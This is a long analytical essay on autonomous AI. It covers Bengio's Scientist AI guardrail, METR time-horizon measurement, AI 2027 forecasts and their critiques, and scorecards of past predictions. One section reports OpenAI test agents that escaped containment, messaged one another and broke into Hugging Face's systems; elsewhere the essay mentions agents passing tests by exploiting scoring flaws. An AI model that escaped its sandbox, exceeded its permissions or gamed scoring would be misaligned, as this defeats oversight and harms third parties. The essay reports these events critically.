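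The proof concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the odds of a chosen harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by the size of their errors and show that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the weights are still random, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

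The proof is only a few lines long because nearly all the difficulty is in showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it would have to approve about 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the share could be much larger, because a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise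 one kind of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and such a blind spot may not be rare.

The argument that C is small is more convincing. Training that never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions does not directly push it towards harmful ones. Dangerous predictors could still become more common if the features that make a predictor accurate also happen to make it dangerous.

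The guardrail raises further problems. In this version, it compares the chance of harm if it allows an action, p, with the chance if it doesn't, p₀, and blocks the action when

ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α

An α of 0.7 roughly means blocking anything that doubles the odds of harm. If the patch raises the chance of losing orders from 0.5% to 2.6%, the log-odds rise by about 1.7, so the guardrail blocks it. A rise from 10% to 15% adds more than twice as much risk, but the guardrail allows it because the log-odds rise by only about 0.5. Small increases can also add up. If 100 actions each add 0.05, together they multiply the odds of harm by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the whole sequence is safe, as well as each step.

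The rule also treats doing nothing as the cautious choice, even though the shop would then go on charging people twice. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also assumes that the data contains enough information to recognise the hazard.

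### Would it stay a predictor?

Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 how someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. They would have it answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, but whoever runs the system could add that memory with ordinary software. A user could also ask how much each of 1,000 actions would raise profits, carry out the best one and repeat, which would work even if the AI had no goals of its own.

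LawZero is also working on agents that use the predictor, so its proposal is mainly an argument against hidden goals. Such an agent's goal would be written in code that people can inspect, which would be a real improvement on an LLM agent. But an agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful action in 1,000, and an agent tries 1,000 different harmful actions with independent results, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

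Predictions can also influence events. Suppose savers trust the predictor, so that they withdraw their money and the bank fails if it predicts failure, but the bank survives if it predicts survival. Either prediction would be accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. The 2025 proposal was to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but that answer may become wrong once someone publishes it. The 2026 version lets the surrounding software choose between such predictions by explicit rules, for example by preferring the one that leads to less harm. People can inspect this choice, but it still determines whether the bank fails.

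The hardest objection is that rivals may build agents anyway, for the competitive reasons Gwern gives. LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, its safety case doesn't allow developers to start from an existing LLM or reward the predictor for results in the world, and rivals would go on doing both. Bengio and colleagues accept that society may deploy powerful agents whether or not it is wise, and offer the Scientist AI as a guardrail for them. It could make those agents safer, but only if the companies that run them install it and accept the delay. Bengio and colleagues also admit that treaties and regulation can't remove the risk completely, and suggest that a safe superintelligent agent might one day be needed to defend against a rogue one.

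### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, seventeen months after Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face published their warning, AI agents attacked the company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. It said the attack hadn't affected its customers' data.

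ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports, citing METR's investigation, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It adds that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had also gone out of control.

There is a good case for blaming poor containment. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that analysts said OpenAI should have isolated the tests completely. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already found ways to message one another in May and had caused an outage in early July. OpenAI also claims in the report that the guardrails in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, those guardrails might have stopped the attack,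 but OpenAI hadn't applied them to this test.

Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to. Nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concludes that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This fits Bengio's warning about goal misspecification, since the agents pursued a goal people had given them by means nobody had approved. The incident is much weaker evidence for his fear of AI that wants to survive or gain power, because OpenAI says the attack was a by-product of trying to do well on the test.

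The number of agents also made containment harder. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Only one or two are likely to escape if the agents can't communicate, but if they can, one agent's discovery may let all of them out.

OpenAI promised stricter network restrictions and more isolated tests. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in another training run got past network restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards.

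These later events weaken the view that the July attack was a single lapse in containment. When OpenAI wasn't confident that it could contain its agents, it reduced their autonomy by taking away their tools. Developers can seal off a test, but an agent that refunds customers needs access to real accounts. The incidents therefore count against giving capable agents broad access before anyone can reliably limit what they do with it. They are weaker evidence against using an agent that has access to one shop's software and works under the normal safeguards.

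### Agents that work perfectly

Better containment wouldn't answer the economic objection. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warns against concentrating on AI that imitates people. In the summary quoted by *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), he says that as machines become better substitutes for workers, they lose economic and political power and depend more on whoever controls the machines. If AI instead helps people do things they couldn't do before, they can still insist on a share of what it produces.

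Suppose a programmer produces work worth $150,000 a year. If an agent can do the same work for $5,000, her employer has little reason to pay her more than $5,000. If she uses a tool that increases the value of her work to $250,000 but is useless without her skill, her employer loses far more if she leaves, and she can ask for a raise. The size of the raise depends on how many other people can use the tool equally well.

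The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson make a similar case for what they call pro-worker AI, which makes workers' skills more valuable and creates new tasks for them. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) says that Acemoglu and Johnson, like Brynjolfsson, think society can steer AI in this direction. It suggests tax breaks or research funding for such tools, for example ones that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil.

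The economists' argument is against replacing workers, not against autonomy itself. An assistant that doubles a programmer's output can cost jobs if her employer doesn't need more software. An agent that checks every payment overnight may replace nobody if nobody did that work before. A tool can also help one group of workers and hurt another, for example by letting beginners do work that used to require an expert. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore ask which tasks a system takes over and who can use it, as well as how much it does alone.

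Brynjolfsson also claims that businesses and governments have too much incentive to automate, and taxes can be one cause. Suppose a worker earns $80,000 and her employer pays another $20,000 in employment taxes, while an agent that does the same job costs $90,000 and isn't taxed. The employer saves $10,000 by replacing her, even though the agent costs more than her wages. Taxing both equally would remove that incentive, but it wouldn't save her job once the agent's price fell below $80,000.

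## How are forecasts of autonomous AI made, and do the criticisms hold?

Most public forecasts of when an agent could do a programmer's whole job start from the time horizon, a measurement METR introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI 2027, the best-known forecast, extended the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could do all of an AI company's programming. It then argued that AI research would speed up until it produced superintelligence.

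### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR paid these people extra for speed or success, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the research. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people complete in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR then gives AI agents the same tasks with no time limit and records how often each agent succeeds.

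The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a person five hours.

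GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes in early 2025, so the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Among more recent models, it has doubled about every four months.

### Where the measurement runs out

METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's horizon, and it has had very few tasks long enough for the newest models to fail. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR said its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

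Cheating makes the problem worse, because an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate rule. The highest figure is at least about 24 times the lowest. If the estimates double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

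METR responded on 20 November with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

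That result supports an older complaint about the original tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software could score every task, none involved working with other agents, and few punished mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledged the limits of its tasks from the start. The trend is good evidence about self-contained programming, but those limits make it much weaker evidence about jobs.

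### Half the time isn't good enough

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability. METR also publishes time horizons for 80% success, and comparing them with the 50% horizons shows something about how models fail.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with every extra h minutes:

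P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting this to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table's measurements for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
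|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so its success rate must fall more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts. METR's curve fits both of Opus 4.5's horizons if β is about 0.58. It then predicts more success than Ord's model on eight-hour tasks (43% versus 32%), but also more failure on four-minute tasks (8% versus 1%).

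One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an AI. If a model always fails a fifth of the tasks at every length and rarely fails the rest, its success rate stays below 80%, so it has no 80% horizon even though its 50% horizon may be long. An employer who knew which tasks it always fails could avoid assigning them and rely on the model for much longer tasks than its average success rate suggests. Another possible reason is that models recover from some of their mistakes, which helps most on long tasks.

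Measurement error may also explain some of the gap. A commenter in *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion, suggests that it has inflated the recent 50% estimates. The gap has also not grown consistently. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so its 80% horizon was at most about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

### What happens on real work

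The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies supersedes these estimates. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for badly specified tasks. Extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 41 and 33 times longer.

Differences in familiarity with the work explain much of that gap. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, and Naam accepts that someone who knows the work can be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR would call ten hours long might take a company's own engineer one hour. That leaves a factor of three or four to be explained by everything else that makes real work harder.

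His claim about the rate of progress matters more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the two groups of tasks as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's type of curve, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes to 2.4 hours. It doubled every five months, which is close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. On this evidence, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable at short ones.

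A curve through two points is a rough guide, especially when it extends from hours down to minutes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, and such unevenness keeps an 80% horizon short. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

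### From horizons to an automated coder

AI 2027's forecasters wanted to know when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming of an AI company's researchers 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. They also used a second method based on benchmarks, but the one that extends METR's trend works like this:

1. Take the current 80% horizon, which they set at 15 minutes in early 2025.
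2. Choose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years.
3. Extend the trend until it reaches that horizon, and add a few months for the AI to become cheap.
4. Shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

The fourth step can make a large difference. If AI raised the pace of research steadily from normal to double, 45 months of progress would take 30 months.

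For the third step, the forecasters gave about a 40% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and about 40% to something faster. In the faster version the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. After t months it is

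H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 220 hours | 19 billion hours |

AI 2027 assumes that a superhuman coder would make AI research several times faster, and that this would soon produce an AI that is also better than people at choosing experiments, which would then improve itself even faster. None of the authors had 2027 as their median forecast, the year by which they thought this was as likely as not to happen, but they argued that 2027 was plausible.

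### titotal's critique

The most thorough criticism of this model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the code and objected above all to the faster curve. The date at which that curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. An AI could start with a horizon of one nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and it would still get there before the end of 2029, because the 95 doublings it needs would take less than 45 months.

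The same feature hides the forecasters' largest disagreement. With 2,000 working hours in a year, Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. These are the results of the third step alone:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two thresholds are more than two years apart if the horizon grows exponentially, but only eight months apart if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast therefore depends more on that percentage than on what the forecasters think a superhuman coder must be able to do, yet the original code used a fixed 10%, with no uncertainty. If each doubling took 5% less time, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

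titotal also found the reasons for the faster curve weak. The forecasters had argued, for example, that companies now release models sooner after training them. But this would make recent progress look faster than it really was, so it points the other way, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. They also suggested that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubts this for LLMs, because the web has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

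Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, and his updated version added uncertainty about the 10%. He defended publishing an imperfect model, saying that it shows the reasoning and gives others something to improve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, makes a similar argument, although its author had already set the chance of the faster curve to about zero when running the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data.

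The faster curve has a better argument in its favor than the ones titotal examined. An AI that could do anything a person can, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is ever built, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. But this doesn't show that the speed-up has begun, or that 10% is the right number.

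At the end of 2025 the authors replaced the whole model. The new one predicts an "automated coder" first and treats the ability to choose good experiments as a separate skill that AI has to acquire afterwards. It also assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, which is the main reason its first forecasts were years later than the original model's. titotal's critique was therefore largely right about the earlier 2025 model, but it doesn't refute the current one.

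### Does slow adoption matter?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, raised a different objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish three things that forecasts tend to treat as one: better AI methods, products built on those methods, and changes in how people work to use those products. The last is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers.

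They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The low success rates on real work support their general point, and so does a test in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model in that test met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of an employee.

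But AI 2027's argument requires only a few AI companies to use their own models, not hospitals or factories to change, and these companies adopt AI very quickly. At OpenAI, average agent time per researcher has risen from half a working day to 5.7 working days per day, according to the Russian report, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October. Slow adoption elsewhere could delay mass unemployment by decades while AI research sped up. It would also leave AI companies with less income to spend on research, but in 2026 investors were still supplying plenty of money.

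### Does faster research compound?

AI can speed up research without setting off the runaway process that AI 2027 describes. If each doubling of ability makes research f times faster, but the next doubling needs d times as much work, the time per doubling is multiplied by d/f. With f = 1.5 and d = 1.35, the factor is 0.9, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as AI 2027 assumed. With f = 1.5 and d = 2, the factor is 1.33, so each doubling takes a third longer than the last even though AI keeps making research faster.

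The best evidence for a large speed-up is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

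Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had set itself a warning line at two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic said that its models hadn't reached that line, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they already had.

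The speed-up is less clear outside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. On OpenAI's own version of the index, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI finds 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, OpenAI's pace is a doubling every 3.7 months, compared with 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate, which is faster but far from a takeoff. He also argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

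The index is a weak basis for claims about compounding. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same improvement in ability. Gaining twice as many points a year is therefore not necessarily twice as much progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also warns that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check.

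AI's results without people are less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The two best models could each spend up to $10,000, enough to buy a gain of about 4% from people, but gained only about 1% and 1.5%. Both models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than those Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

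Compounding could happen without autonomous agents, since better assistants could keep making researchers faster. But the pace would have to keep rising, and METR's analysis found only one change of pace, in about October 2025, which could equally be a step from one steady pace to another. If the pace at Anthropic has clearly risen again by late 2027 without a matching rise in spending, the case for compounding will be much stronger.

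### Which criticisms change the date?

Objections to the length of METR's tasks mostly delay the forecast. If AI 2027's horizons are 100 times too long for real work, as Naam estimates, exponential growth makes up the difference in 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at four months per doubling. Dropping the faster curve delays the third step of the 2025 model by 16 to 36 months, depending on the threshold.

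The reliability figures are more serious, because they cast doubt on the pace as well as the starting point. The 80% horizon would have to double about seven times to grow from 17 minutes to a 40-hour week. That would take a little over two years at METR's pace, but 11 years at the pace implied by OpenAI's March and October figures. The second estimate could easily be wrong by years, since it depends on a small difference between two rough fits. Even so, companies that want to leave agents unsupervised need 80% or 99% reliability, and nobody has shown that the horizon at either level grows as steadily on real work as the 50% horizon does on METR's tasks.

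METR's results on judgement could change AI 2027's conclusion, because the forecast depends on AI that can choose which experiments are worth running. Training on tasks that software can check may never teach this well. In that case, agents could complete a month of well-specified programming and still need a person to decide what to program. AI research would then speed up only until researchers' decisions took most of the time, after which progress would depend on how fast people could make them.

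## Whose predictions have come true so far?

It is too early to judge forecasts about 2027, but people on both sides also made predictions about specific earlier years. The fairest way to judge those is by their original wording, including hedges such as "may" and "perhaps".

### What the skeptics predicted

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later, and GPT-5 went on to score more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the Hendrycks test. Marcus also pointed to NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time. In a 2021 contest, a program built on symbolic rules had beaten the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1, and he took this as a sign that deep learning struggles with anything new. GPT-6 Astra has since won ARC Prize's unfamiliar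 games, although those are much smaller than NetHack.

Developers have since done more than make networks bigger, but the newer systems still use deep learning, which his title said was hitting a wall. He was closer to right about trustworthiness. He cited a Google paper in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy, and three years later GPT-5 still scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' questions testing whether a model avoids false answers.

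LeCun predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explains this. By 2023, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. They may have seen his example, since the interview was online, but they could also handle versions with other objects. He was wrong about this case, but his broader claim about noisy physical environments remains open.

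Karpathy's prediction is the most recent of the three. In October 2025 he said of AI agents that "it's just not working" and that fixing the problems would take about a decade (Coacci, 2025). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. By February he was saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", according to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* (2026). One agent had built him a dashboard for his home cameras in 30 minutes, a job he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

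If Karpathy meant that useful agents were ten years away, he was wrong within about two months, at least for programming. But as Willison (2025) pointed out at the time, Karpathy had defined an agent as something like an employee or intern you would hire, and by that definition his prediction could still come true. In January he said that agents make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, and in February that they still needed human direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

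### What the optimists predicted

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent came out in July and struggled to attract users, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Claude Code did much better, with sales running at over $500 million a year by September. Companies did start using agents in 2025, mostly for programming, but there is little sign that agents changed the output of companies in general. That October, even the best agent failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Altman's forecast deserves little credit, because he said only that this "may" happen and so couldn't have been proved wrong.

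Amodei wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. He defined it as a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes further criteria: the system could work alone for days or weeks on a task, as a smart employee would, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

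With the year nearly over, Claude has helped prove a famous theorem, but the part of Amodei's prediction about working alone hasn't come true. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most half-day research tasks on their own. Amodei did hedge his prediction with "could". Anthropic's own forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is firmer and has a few months left.

Some optimistic predictions missed their deadlines by less than expected. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis eleven months after the deadline. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

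### AI 2027's grades

Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, already had a good record. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Some events, such as American limits on chip exports to China, came sooner than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write AI 2027, so he is not an independent judge.

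The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has graded its predictions for 2025. Here are four of them:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

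For each numerical prediction, the AI Futures Project estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. The best SWE-bench score, which started at 72%, rose about a fifth as much as predicted. The overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. That figure is an average by category, which the project preferred because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. In July 2026 the project raised its overall figure to about 75%.

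One of their grades is too generous. They say that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace their original model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fair grade. Their lowest grade, for how much AI speeds up software research, may be too harsh. A member of the team told the blog Second Thoughts that it was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the time of the forecast.

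At 65% of the pace, 21 months of the scenario would take about 32 months. That moves the start of the runaway phase from the beginning to the end of 2027, and the authors thought a slowdown in spending on computing would delay it into 2028.

By November 2026 they thought reality had overtaken the scenario on its most important measure. METR's figures for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold speed-up with about 80% of the gain due to AI, put AI's contribution at

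1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3, which would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.24. Anthropic says the evidence it withheld from METR's report could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

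The scenario looks worse on another measure. The original model implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours early in the year. To reach three weeks, the horizon would have to double about five times, which would take about 20 months at four months per doubling.

### Benchmarks and deployment

When Marcus and LeCun were wrong, it was usually because they underestimated what AI could do on tests and well-defined problems. The optimists' mistakes were mostly about how soon AI would do people's jobs. In the oldest example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the work within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote in Nautilus that deep learning hadn't replaced a single radiologist.

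Even people who follow the tests closely have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February, it would reach nearly 70 hours by December. METR's old tasks couldn't measure a horizon that long, so it may never be possible to check her forecast properly.

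The pattern has exceptions in both directions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They also predicted only about half of AI companies' actual sales. High sales don't show that AI is replacing workers, though, since a company can spend a great deal on AI that its staff use as an assistant.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

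On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, though not with ten completely separate systems. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he does. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task that nobody has attempted if it looks feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

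| Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | No agreed test |
| Answer questions about a new novel in the same way | No agreed test, though a novel fits in a current model's context |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | No agreed test |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Partly met: Astra won ARC Prize's small games |
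| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No agreed test |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No agreed test |
| Write Pulitzer-level books almost unaided | No agreed test and no known success |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays almost unaided | No agreed test and no known success |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries almost unaided | Not met |
| Turn published proofs into code that software can check | The rules describe a test on 20 papers; no known result |

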